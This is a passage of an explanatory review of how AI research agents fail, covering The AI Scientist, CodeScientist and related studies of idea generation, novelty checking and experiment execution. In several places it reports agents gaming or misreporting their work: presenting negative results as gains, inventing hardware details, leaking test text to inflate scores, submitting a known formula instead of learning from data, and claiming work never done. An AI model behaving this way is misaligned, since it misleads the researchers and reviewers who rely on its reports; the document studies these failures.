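# How AI research agents fail, and what human input adds to automated research

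## What is an AI research agent, and where can people take part in its work?

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out several steps of scientific research itself. Its core is a large language model, a program that learns from text and can write both prose and computer code. A scaffold of software and instructions lets the model run code, search the web, keep notes and move on to the next task. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes agents as language models "connected to tools and run in a loop". The most ambitious systems take a project from the first idea to a finished paper. Most of these work in machine learning, where computers learn from data, because experiments there run as code and need no laboratory.

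The ambition to automate research is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. A later machine called Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them with laboratory robots and revised them based on the results. Each worked in one narrow field. Language models made far more general systems possible, and since 2024 several of these systems have written complete papers.

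### One idea, six stages

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides a research project into eight stages, the last of which is publicity. Six steps matter for how an agent arrives at a finding: idea, plan, code, analysis, paper and review. Together they form the research pipeline. A real example of what happens at each step comes from The AI Scientist-v2, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*).

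The system started from the theme of a scientific workshop on negative and unexpected results. It proposed research ideas and searched a database of papers to see whether anyone had published them before. One idea concerned compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as someone who knows "jump" and "twice" can follow "jump twice". The system proposed to encourage this ability with a penalty during training:

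total loss = task error + λ × penalty

Training adjusts a neural network to make the total loss small, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In the version the system eventually implemented, the penalty grew when the network's numerical codes for two successive symbols differed a lot.

The plan included tests on SCAN and COGS, two artificial data sets for this kind of generalization, and then on machine translation and a set of geography questions. It also included a comparison with rival methods and ablations, which are experiments that remove or vary one part of a system to see what that part contributes.

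The next stage was coding and debugging. The AI Scientist-v2 runs several versions of a program at once, and a language model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next round of changes. Versions that crash go back for repair with their error messages. The search starts with a working prototype, then moves on to tuning the settings, running the main experiments and running the ablations. The plan narrowed during this stage, and the experiments in the finished paper used short, computer-generated arithmetic expressions, without the planned translation and geography tests.

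In the analysis, the system plotted its saved results, and a model that can read images criticized the plots. The penalty had not helped and had sometimes made the network worse. The system then wrote this up as a negative result in a conference-style paper with references. It credited a well-known network design from 1997 to a 2016 textbook, and it made a claim that contradicted the paper's own figure.

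The last stage is review, which can be done by human referees or by an AI reviewer, a language model that fills in a conference's review form. This paper went to both. The developers also examined the code and found that about 57 percent of the test items also occurred in the training data. Yamada, Lange and colleagues explain in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) that the program had drawn both sets at random from the same generator and never checked for duplicates. This is a serious defect in a paper about generalizing to new items, because a network can answer repeated items from memory. The error arose in the code and remained uncorrected through analysis and writing. Kong and colleagues warn that later stages can amplify an early mistake like this when nobody checks for it.

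### Where a person can enter

Human input is any research decision, selection, comment or check that a person supplies to the pipeline. People can provide it at every stage. The right-hand column below shows what people did for the penalty paper, according to the 2025 and 2026 accounts by its developers.

| Stage | What a person can do | What people did for the penalty paper |
|---|---|---|
| Before the idea | Set the topic, choose source papers, supply tested code | Supplied the workshop's theme, but no code |
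| Idea | Select, reject or comment | Selected it from a batch of 25 and left it unedited |
| Plan | Approve or amend | Nothing |
| Code and analysis | Fix bugs, check results against the run logs (the record of what the experiments did) | Kept one of eight experimental attempts |
| Paper | Edit the text, choose among drafts | Chose one of 24 drafts and changed no text |
| Review | Referee the paper, read the code | Did both |

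These inputs take very different amounts of time. Writing a tested code base can take days, while an expert comment (a specialist's short note on a proposed idea) takes minutes. Such comments are the distinctive human input in CodeScientist, a 2025 system for computational experiments.

A person can take part at any of these points or at none, so systems range from "fully automated" to "human-guided". Some systems let users choose how much people take part. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, which has three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise the system's goals and analyses in every round. In semi-pilot mode, they step in only at the analysis, and in autopilot mode, they don't step in at all. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, recommends that even at its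 most autonomous level, the researcher still provide an idea and a plan, then check in from time to time while the agent keeps working.

Labels for how automated a system is can mislead. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, sets out five levels, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where routine research needs no human. It places The AI Scientist at L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", although the developers call the same system fully automated. Both descriptions are defensible, because the developers are describing who does the work within a run, while the survey's level depends on who decides whether the result is any good. In what follows, "fully automated" means that a run goes from idea to paper with no human research input after the start. This definition does not cover selection among finished runs, which is also important.

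More recent work is more automated. In 2026 Gusev and Bernal Neira gave large groups of coding agents a statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but most of the human work was left for the final review, which they estimate would take them months to complete.

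### The AI Scientist and its three workshop papers

The AI Scientist is the best-documented case of near-full automation. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented the original version as the first system to automate machine learning research from idea to paper. Each paper cost less than $15. A person still had to write a code template, a small working experiment that the system then modified. The 2025 version did not need templates.

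To test that version, the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI. The penalty paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand, so it never went through the final step, a meta-review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organizers could in theory have rejected it at that stage. In March 2026, *Nature* published the work as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), which reports that the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference.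 The team's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

According to the first technical report, people chose from two batches of roughly twenty ideas each. The supplement to the 2026 article gives larger numbers, with people picking three ideas from 25 in core machine learning and 136 in applied fields. For those three ideas, the system made 30 experimental attempts and wrote 37 drafts. People also chose several real-world data sets for the applied paper and steered the system toward fields such as agriculture and public health.

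The developers argue that this filtering only saved money, since the same three papers would have appeared without it, among many weaker ones. That is a fair argument about who wrote the papers, but it does little to show how far to trust the system's next one, because people had to pick the three from 37 drafts, partly by checking whether the code did what the idea described. Yamada and colleagues state openly in their 2025 report that they aimed to get at least one paper through peer review, not to measure how often the system could do so.

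In their 2026 supplement, Yamada and colleagues list the system's failures just as candidly. It generates similar ideas from run to run, and many are too hard for it to implement. Code that runs can still contain subtle errors. Comparisons between methods are often unfair because one method gets a larger network or more computing time. In its write-ups, the system sometimes presents a negative result as an improvement, and it invents details such as the hardware used. The developers advise readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their scientific content at face value.

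All of this comes from models released by mid-2025, and the developers' AI reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models. The list is a good guide to the kinds of failure to look for, but it does not show how often they occur in current agents.

### What counts as success, and who decides

Two qualities matter most in judging a finding. Soundness is how well the methods and evidence support the claims. Novelty is how far the finding goes beyond the published literature. A careful repetition of known work is sound without being novel, and a striking claim from a faulty program is the reverse. Yield combines the two in one number:

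yield = ideas that end in a finding judged both sound and novel ÷ ideas tried

The yield for the workshop papers is one in three if only three ideas count as tried, but one in 161 if every idea the system generated counts. The one success is also disputable, because it is the paper with the overlapping test data. A yield therefore means little until its author says what counted as a try and who judged the result.

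Of the four common ways to judge an agent's work, the cheapest is automatic scoring on a fixed metric. MLE-Bench, for example, enters agents in 75 past data-science competitions and compares their scores with those of human entrants. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as objective, repeatable and easy to scale. But these tests cover only tasks with a measure of success fixed in advance, so they cannot show whether an agent can choose a question worth asking or recognize what evidence would answer it. A bug can also inflate an agent's score. The AI Scientist sometimes got impressive scores on text prediction because its code had leaked the upcoming text to the model.

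Blind peer review allows open-ended work and holds it to the same standard as human papers, but its decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers also don't check everything. One reviewer of the penalty paper misread its unclear wording and described the penalty as acting on the wrong part of the network. Another gave a confidence rating that allowed for the possibility that they had not understood central parts of the paper. The developers' summary of the reviewers' criticisms does not mention the overlapping data.

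An acceptance can also hide any number of failures, because a paper costs so little to generate. If each submission independently has a probability *p* of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance from *n* submissions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system whose papers are accepted one time in ten would have an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance from twenty submissions. A developer who announced only that acceptance would be telling the truth, but readers would learn almost nothing about the system's reliability. Sakana AI did disclose its two rejections, but referees never reviewed the drafts it didn't submit.

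With expert rubrics, specialists score an agent's outputs on set criteria, such as soundness and novelty, using a scale for each. They can read code and run logs as well as the paper, and they can score every output, including those no developer would submit. Reading the code can reveal problems such as the data overlap that Sakana AI's internal review found. The method's weakness is that scores depend on how well the graders know the topic, how long they look and whether they have a stake in the system, as Sakana AI's reviewers did.

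In the newest grading method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judge the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders know where the difficulties lie because they have already spent months on the question. But they also know that an AI wrote the submission, and they may favor the approach they took themselves. Each evaluation takes days of expert time, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents succeed.

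## Why are agents' ideas often too broad, too alike or not new?

An idea for an automated experiment must be one that the agent can build with the tools it has, and the experiment must produce an answer that researchers couldn't already read elsewhere. Meeting one of these demands makes it harder to meet the other, and which one an idea fails depends a good deal on where the idea came from.

### Broad ideas and runnable ones

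Idea generators usually start from published papers or existing code. Papers cover a whole field, but a model that draws on them freely tends to propose projects too broad for an agent to carry out. Ideas that start from existing code tend to be narrower. The first AI Scientist, for example, started from code templates, so its ideas stayed close to code that already ran.

In pilot studies for *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the ideas were too complex or too open-ended for the system's own experiment builder. Some required it to download and modify whatever models and benchmarks (standard test sets) the source papers mentioned. The researchers then showed the idea generator what code was available by adding summaries of tested code for common jobs, such as calling a language model or loading a simulated environment, to each prompt. Each prompt also contained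 two papers drawn at random from a collection that a person had chosen. Each idea had to follow a fixed format that included a hypothesis, a metric, a baseline (the existing or simpler method for comparison), a small pilot experiment and a list of the code it would need.

The slots are useful because a vague idea can sound complete. Suppose an agent proposes that "language-model agents would act more sensibly if they remembered what causes what". Nobody can run that. A runnable version has to settle at least four things:

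| To be fixed | A runnable choice |
|---|---|
| Task | CookingWorld, a text game about finding ingredients and preparing a meal |
| Baseline | The same agent with the memory removed |
| Metric | Share of games won |
| Sample size | About 450 games for each agent |

The baseline and the sample size largely decide whether the result means anything. Several of the findings that Jansen and colleagues rejected came from comparing an agent with one that acted at random, which is easy to beat. Three others disappeared when they reran the experiments with more samples. In another experiment, an agent with an added record of its subtasks scored 0.183 against 0.117 without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. If those scores were win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula would give the number of games each agent needs:

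n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 450

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

Even with the code summaries, a person did much of the narrowing. CodeScientist generated about 2,000 ideas, and a specialist picked 50 that looked feasible and different enough from one another. Six of those led to findings that passed both outside review and a code inspection.

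### The same idea many times over

The specialist had to look for differences because most of the 2,000 ideas were close to duplicates. Many had the form "apply method X to benchmark Y". Ten methods and ten benchmarks give 100 such ideas, but a researcher might see only a handful of distinct questions among them.

Software that removes duplicates usually converts each idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts cover much the same subject, and the software discards one of the pair if it exceeds a threshold. Jansen and colleagues found that many duplicates got through. Changing the benchmark changes much of an idea's vocabulary, which can push the cosine below the threshold even though the question is the same. A lower threshold would catch more of these duplicates, but it would also discard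 different questions about the same subject, such as whether a memory helps an agent and whether it slows the agent down.

Generating more ideas mostly produces near-duplicates. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid repeating them. After they removed near-duplicates, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, only about 5 percent of the ideas remained, or roughly 200 per topic.

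That model dates from mid-2024, but studies of newer models also find a narrow range of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, asked for a new idea, and compared it with the published paper's idea. Depending on the model, 47 to 64 percent of the AI ideas tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. In one-sentence summaries of ideas from two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb 34 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the human ideas. People were far more likely to replace one faulty part of an existing method.

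To measure the overall spread, Chen and colleagues sorted the ideas into seven kinds of research gap and calculated the normalized entropy:

H = −(1 ÷ log₂ 7) × Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of ideas in each category. H equals 1 when the ideas are spread evenly over all seven categories and 0 when they all fall into one. The human ideas scored 0.93, and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human ideas had all passed peer review and each model had a single attempt. But rewording the prompt made little difference, and giving two models summaries of the full papers moved them slightly further from the human pattern.

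Agents that can search the literature and revise their ideas do a little better. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent designs and five models. Within a research area, the AI ideas were only about 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers. The larger difference was in their distance from the five papers each run started with. On a scale where 0 means the same direction in embedding space, the AI ideas were 0.32 away on average, and later human papers that cited the same work were 0.41 away. A single prompt with no agent scaffold stayed closest, at 0.27. The design that moved furthest, at 0.38, had several agents discuss each proposal and told them to produce something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

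### What 6,749 scientists were asked to rate

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI hypotheses about problems from their own papers. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, leaving out the hypotheses, and 26 models used this material to propose new ones. Each scientist received five and was asked to rate them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. That is about one scientist for every 18 papers, but Bao and colleagues found no difference between respondents and non-respondents on any characteristic they could observe.

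Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses for a given paper were so alike that Bao and colleagues call them a "hivemind". Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, covered a wider range. Chen and colleagues, however, found that two models' ideas became narrower when their reasoning mode was switched on. In one of them, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50 to 71 percent. Both results can be true, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. A model that mostly proposes connections can still propose to connect many different things. Chen and colleagues' test isolates the effect of reasoning better because it compares each model with itself, but it covers only two models.

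Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, which claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Every model proposed them even less often, including two agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to journals publishing few null results, which leaves models with few examples to learn from. Such an agent will seldom set out to show that a popular technique makes no difference, even though that finding can be sound and novel. The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper did report a negative result, but its hypothesis was that the penalty would help.

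### High ratings before the experiment, lower ones after

AI ideas are narrow, but they can still impress experts. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write one idea for a new way to prompt language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 49 ideas on the same topics, and one of the researchers running the study picked another set of 49 from the agent's output by hand. A model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide their origin. In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. They also rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm that difference.

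Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people do the research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea without revealing its source. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Another group of 58 specialists wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. The mean scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were as follows:

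| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' lead. The AI ideas finished lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance.

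A more likely explanation than poor execution is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and some said they had assumed it would when scoring it. Once they had results, they noticed weak baselines, missing analyses and high computing costs. Researchers did spend somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours, against 113), but reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

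Over-ambitious plans explain a small part of the drop. Six AI ideas called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. One AI idea had received high excitement scores largely because it planned to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for lacking them. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The researchers also changed the metric about twice as often per AI idea as per human idea, so even a detailed, step-by-step proposal left open some of the choices in the CookingWorld example.

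These ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current agents. Unexecuted ideas are still hard to rate, though, and expert raters have biases. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, although they rated those ideas as less novel.

Automated ratings are not yet a substitute for scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues gave three AI models the same instructions as the scientists and had them score the same hypotheses. The correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35, so the AI scores accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation in the human ones. The models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Training on the survey's ratings helped. A fairly small model trained this way picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses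 69 percent of the time, while existing evaluation models did little better than chance.

Automated ratings are weak evidence, so it is hard to tell whether newer remedies work. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools that searches the literature, guides a model with patterns drawn from 1,947 accepted and rejected conference papers, and compares the resulting idea with earlier work. Automated judges preferred its ideas to those of unassisted models. They rated the ideas from one of those models, GPT-5.5, high for novelty and low for quality, a combination the paper calls "novel-but-empty". Nobody carried out the ideas, and no human experts rated them.

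### Ideas that are already in print

Experts may also rate an idea as novel because they don't recognize its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 specialists to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents contained copied work and to look for it. The documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four proposals Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by the first AI Scientist. The specialists judged that 18 of the 50 matched an earlier method step by step or took a large part of their method from a few earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, and they confirmed 12 of the 18 cases, or 24 percent of the 50 documents.

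Two of Si and colleagues' four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty by generating several answers and building a "resonance graph" of how similar they were. A 2023 paper had already done this using a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard way to represent such a graph. The rest of the method also matched part by part, and the 2023 paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs.

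Telling people to look for copying may lead them to see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the specialists' similarity score by two points or more. The study also included no human-written proposals, so it cannot show whether AI copies more often than people do. But it shows that expert reviewers can miss a close match when they are not looking for one. For that reason, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) is weak evidence for its more optimistic conclusion that multi-step agent workflows produce less copying than a single prompt. It relies on novelty ratings from six experts and did not check the plans against the literature.

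Software often missed the copying too. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When they showed a second model both the proposal and its source, it recognized about 89 percent of the matches. When the model had to find the source through a literature search, as research agents do, the rate fell to between 51 and 69 percent. Models are fairly good at recognizing a match once they have the right paper, but finding that paper is harder. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin did not detect the copying in any of the 36 proposals they submitted to it.

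A novelty check can also fail by rejecting good ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov. They wrote 380 disguised versions of recent papers, which a check should reject when the original is on its list of earlier work. They also collected 400 AI ideas that a check should accept, because each contained something that researchers later published.

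| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Ideas later published, but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Filter from Si and colleagues' system | 380 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 52% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent, another idea-generating system | 368 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |

Two other checks rejected none of the later-published ideas but accepted most or all of the disguised papers. A check's strictness also varies with the setup. The filter that rejected 96 percent here discarded only about 1 percent of proposals when Gupta and Pruthi ran it with an older model and an open literature search.

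ClaimNov works on individual claims because most good research combines old parts with new ones. It splits a proposal into two or three claims, finds the closest earlier claims of the same type, and rates how fully each one covers the new claim. A stronger model then reads this comparison and gives a verdict. The model wrongly rejected 1.5 percent of the later-published ideas with this comparison, and 11.8 percent when it saw only the abstracts of similar papers. Liu and colleagues inserted one borrowed contribution into each of 100 otherwise new proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 and CoI-Agent accepted 76. But these tests made the search easy, because each disguised paper's source was on a list of only 20 papers, while an agent in actual use has to find it among millions.

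### Letting an agent choose its own question

In most of these studies, people supplied the topic or the source papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) left more to the agent and reported every run. The instructions set only a broad area, the use of new technology on societal problems. In each run, an agent built on a recent OpenAI model wrote at least 12 questions and put each through six checks: whether the study needed the technology, whether someone had already done it, whether the answer followed from the definitions, whether public data could verify the AI's judgments, whether the agent could access the technology, and whether any answer would change a decision.

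The questions were narrow enough to carry out, since all five runs ended in a finished paper without research advice from a person. But they were very alike, because four of the five used the same recent kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images, and two of them relied on the same inventory of American wetlands. No run had access to the others. The agent had written 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, and discarded most of them because the data or software was out of reach, nobody could verify the answer, or close earlier work existed. Fujimura attributes the similarity partly to these checks, which steered the agent toward the same few sources because few recent technologies come with both open outputs and public data to test them against.

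The system's AI reviewer gave all five drafts 2 or 3 out of 5 for novelty and 2 for generality. In 19 of 20 further reviews, two other AI models judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human experts rated the drafts, and automated scores are a poor guide to expert opinion, so the repeated choice of data is stronger evidence of narrowness. The series is also small, and Fujimura changed the plan partway through to count a pilot run as one of the five.

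A sentence or two from a person had a large effect on what the agent asked. In one development run, the instructions named computer science as the field, and 7 of the agent's 15 questions were about storage, caching and similar limits that the instructions had placed on the run. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field, suggested societal problems and open data, and told the agent not to take its topics from those limits. Of the 15 new questions, 14 were about societal problems. In all five reported runs, criticism from another AI model changed what the study compared or measured, but it never changed which question the agent chose.

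## What goes wrong between the idea and the experiment?

An idea that is narrow enough to run can still fail when an agent turns it into code. Sometimes the program crashes or times out, which wastes some computing time but is easy to notice. Other experiments run to the end and produce a table of results, but the code tests something other than the idea, and the results can end up in a paper as a finding.

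### Experiments that never finish

CodeScientist provides a good early measurement of visible failure. Its experiment builder writes a program, runs it, reads the output and error messages, and revises the code until the model judges that the experiment is complete and faithful to the plan. Jansen and colleagues gave each of their 50 selected ideas five separate attempts, with at most 25 rounds of debugging and six hours per attempt. The 250 runs ended as follows:

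| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Completed | 41% |
| Reached the debugging limit | 32% |
| Reached the time limit | 18% |
| Code too long for the model to output | 9% |

The average run cost $4.23 and none reached its $10 limit, so money was not the obstacle. The 41 percent is a lenient count, because the model itself determined when an experiment was complete.

An independent test of the first AI Scientist had a similar result. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the system a small program that predicts film ratings and asked it to find ways to reduce the program's energy use. Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. It often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

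Both evaluations used models from 2024, and the engineering has improved a great deal since then. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports that in tests on 57 medical AI problems, 86 to 93 percent of experiments ran successfully, depending on how much freedom the system had. An experiment counted as successful if training finished, the error fell along the way and the program saved a valid model, whether or not the experiment tested the idea. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that repairs failed experiments automatically. Before running the code, the system also checks it for results typed directly into the program and for ablations that all run the same code.

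*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It tested eight combinations of agent software and model on 100 tasks based on published research. An AI judge examined the code, logs and data from all 800 runs and recorded 12,712 failures. Only 7.9 percent were engineering faults, such as crashes and broken commands. That figure is a share of recorded failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59 percent of CodeScientist's runs that never finished. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on the 50 runs that both labeled. Visible failures remain common in some fields. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), agents often ran out of resources or failed during execution, although incomplete procedures and departures from the required method were even more common.

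### From crashes to wrong answers

Software that prevents crashes can leave an agent with more silent errors. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) measured this in astrophysics with CMBAgent, an open-source research agent. They set 14 tasks that required CAMB, a standard program for calculating patterns in the faint radiation left over from the early universe. They compared three set-ups, all built on the small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, and ran each task ten times. A trial scored zero if it produced no valid output file. Otherwise, its score was the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve.

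| Set-up | Trials with valid output | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9% | about 0 |
| Agent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| Agent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

"Valid" meant only that the file had the right shape and range. The model alone nearly always failed visibly. The agent without documentation usually produced a file, but in about 47 percent of all trials it chose acceptable settings and still calculated the wrong curve. Documentation solved most of these problems. On one task, however, even the agent with documentation usually left out a single option, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000 without causing an error message.

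Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent's more elaborate research mode four larger problems, with five trials each. In one, it had to estimate how fast the universe is expanding from the brightness of exploding stars. These data alone cannot determine the rate, because a star that is intrinsically brighter and farther away looks the same as one that is dimmer and closer. The agent reported a rate anyway, and its figure only reflected the range of values it had assumed at the start. Rawat and Flek requested this estimate in their published prompt, although they treat it as a departure from the instructions. The agent's mistake was failing to warn that the data could not determine the rate.

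On another problem, estimates of the mass of dark matter around a single galaxy differed by a factor of nearly 1,000 between trials, and the agent did not flag the physically implausible values in any of them. The agent also still failed visibly, producing no usable output in four of the five trials on a gravitational lensing problem.

### Code that does less than the plan

An experiment from CodeScientist shows how a program can run correctly, line by line, and still not test its hypothesis. The idea was that an agent playing a text game would do better if it kept a graph of facts about its surroundings and checked those facts before relying on them. The baseline was the same agent without the check. The program therefore had to do four things on each turn:

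1. Read the game's description of the surroundings.
2. Extract facts, such as "the knife is in the drawer", and add them to the graph.
3. Check the facts (in the experimental agent only).
4. Use the graph to choose the next action.

The generated code built the graph but never used it in the fourth step. Both agents picked their actions at random. The system still reported that the agent with the check had outperformed the other, although any difference between two random agents is due to chance. Two of the three outside reviewers, who saw only the paper, rated the result as sound.

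Jansen and colleagues found the error by reading the code. They describe such errors as laborious to detect, because the code usually implements at least part of what the report describes, and the fault may lie in one or a few lines. The programs averaged about 500 lines. A debugging loop may also encourage this kind of error. When a program crashes, the model can use the error message to fix it, but a random choice of action is always valid and never triggers an error message.

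Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 75 requests from researchers' own unfinished projects. One request was to repair the training of a neural network that included KPConv, a component that combines information from neighboring points in space. A DeepSeek model kept the component's name but made it process each point separately, which removed the computation that defined it. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement in 66 percent of its runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 57 percent. All seven models were better at delivering everything the user asked for than at doing it correctly.

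The mismatch is more frequent in full research projects. Fei and colleagues found code that differed from the described method in 72 percent of runs. In one run, the task was to learn from data how to solve a differential equation. The agent found the exact solution in the instructions and submitted that formula without reading the training data, so its error was close to zero. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents submitted 135 papers on open scientific problems, and 114 failed an integrity check. Often the paper, code and plan did not match, or the agent had skipped work it claimed to have done. The newest model, GPT-6-Astra, did much better, passing the check on 11 of its 15 papers.

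### How a comparison creates a false improvement

Even code that follows the plan can mislead if the plan compares the wrong things. One of the four CodeScientist findings that relied on a random baseline concerned an agent that kept track of its goals. Its advantage over a random agent has two parts:

measured gain = gain from the underlying agent + gain from goal tracking

Suppose the random agent wins 2 percent of games and an ordinary language-model agent wins 15 percent. If adding goal tracking to the ordinary agent has no effect, the new agent also wins 15 percent, and the experiment shows a gain of 13 points over the random agent. Running more games only makes the false conclusion look more certain. The right baseline is the same agent without goal tracking, and the gain over that baseline would be zero.

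A small sample can create an improvement even when the baseline is right. If two identical agents each have a probability *p* of winning and play *n* games, the standard deviation of the difference between their win rates is:

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With *p* = 0.15 and 20 games each, this comes to 11 percentage points, so one agent will often look much better than an equally good one. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. CodeScientist flagged an idea if at least one of its five runs looked interesting, and 19 of the 50 ideas met that standard. If each run had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and all five finished, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23 percent. This helps explain the three findings that did not hold up in larger reruns.

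An agent can also skip the baseline. Beel and colleagues asked the first AI Scientist to test e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding back a different part of the data, and the e-fold version saves energy by doing fewer repetitions. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five repetitions, but its code always used two and never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The results made the e-fold version look more accurate, which is impossible by design because its only advantage is saving energy.

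### How a plan drifts

The experiments described so far show an agent's finished code, but not how the agent arrived at it. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) followed four machine-learning projects from idea to outcome. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments. People chose the ideas, and for three of them they first consulted the researchers behind the source papers.

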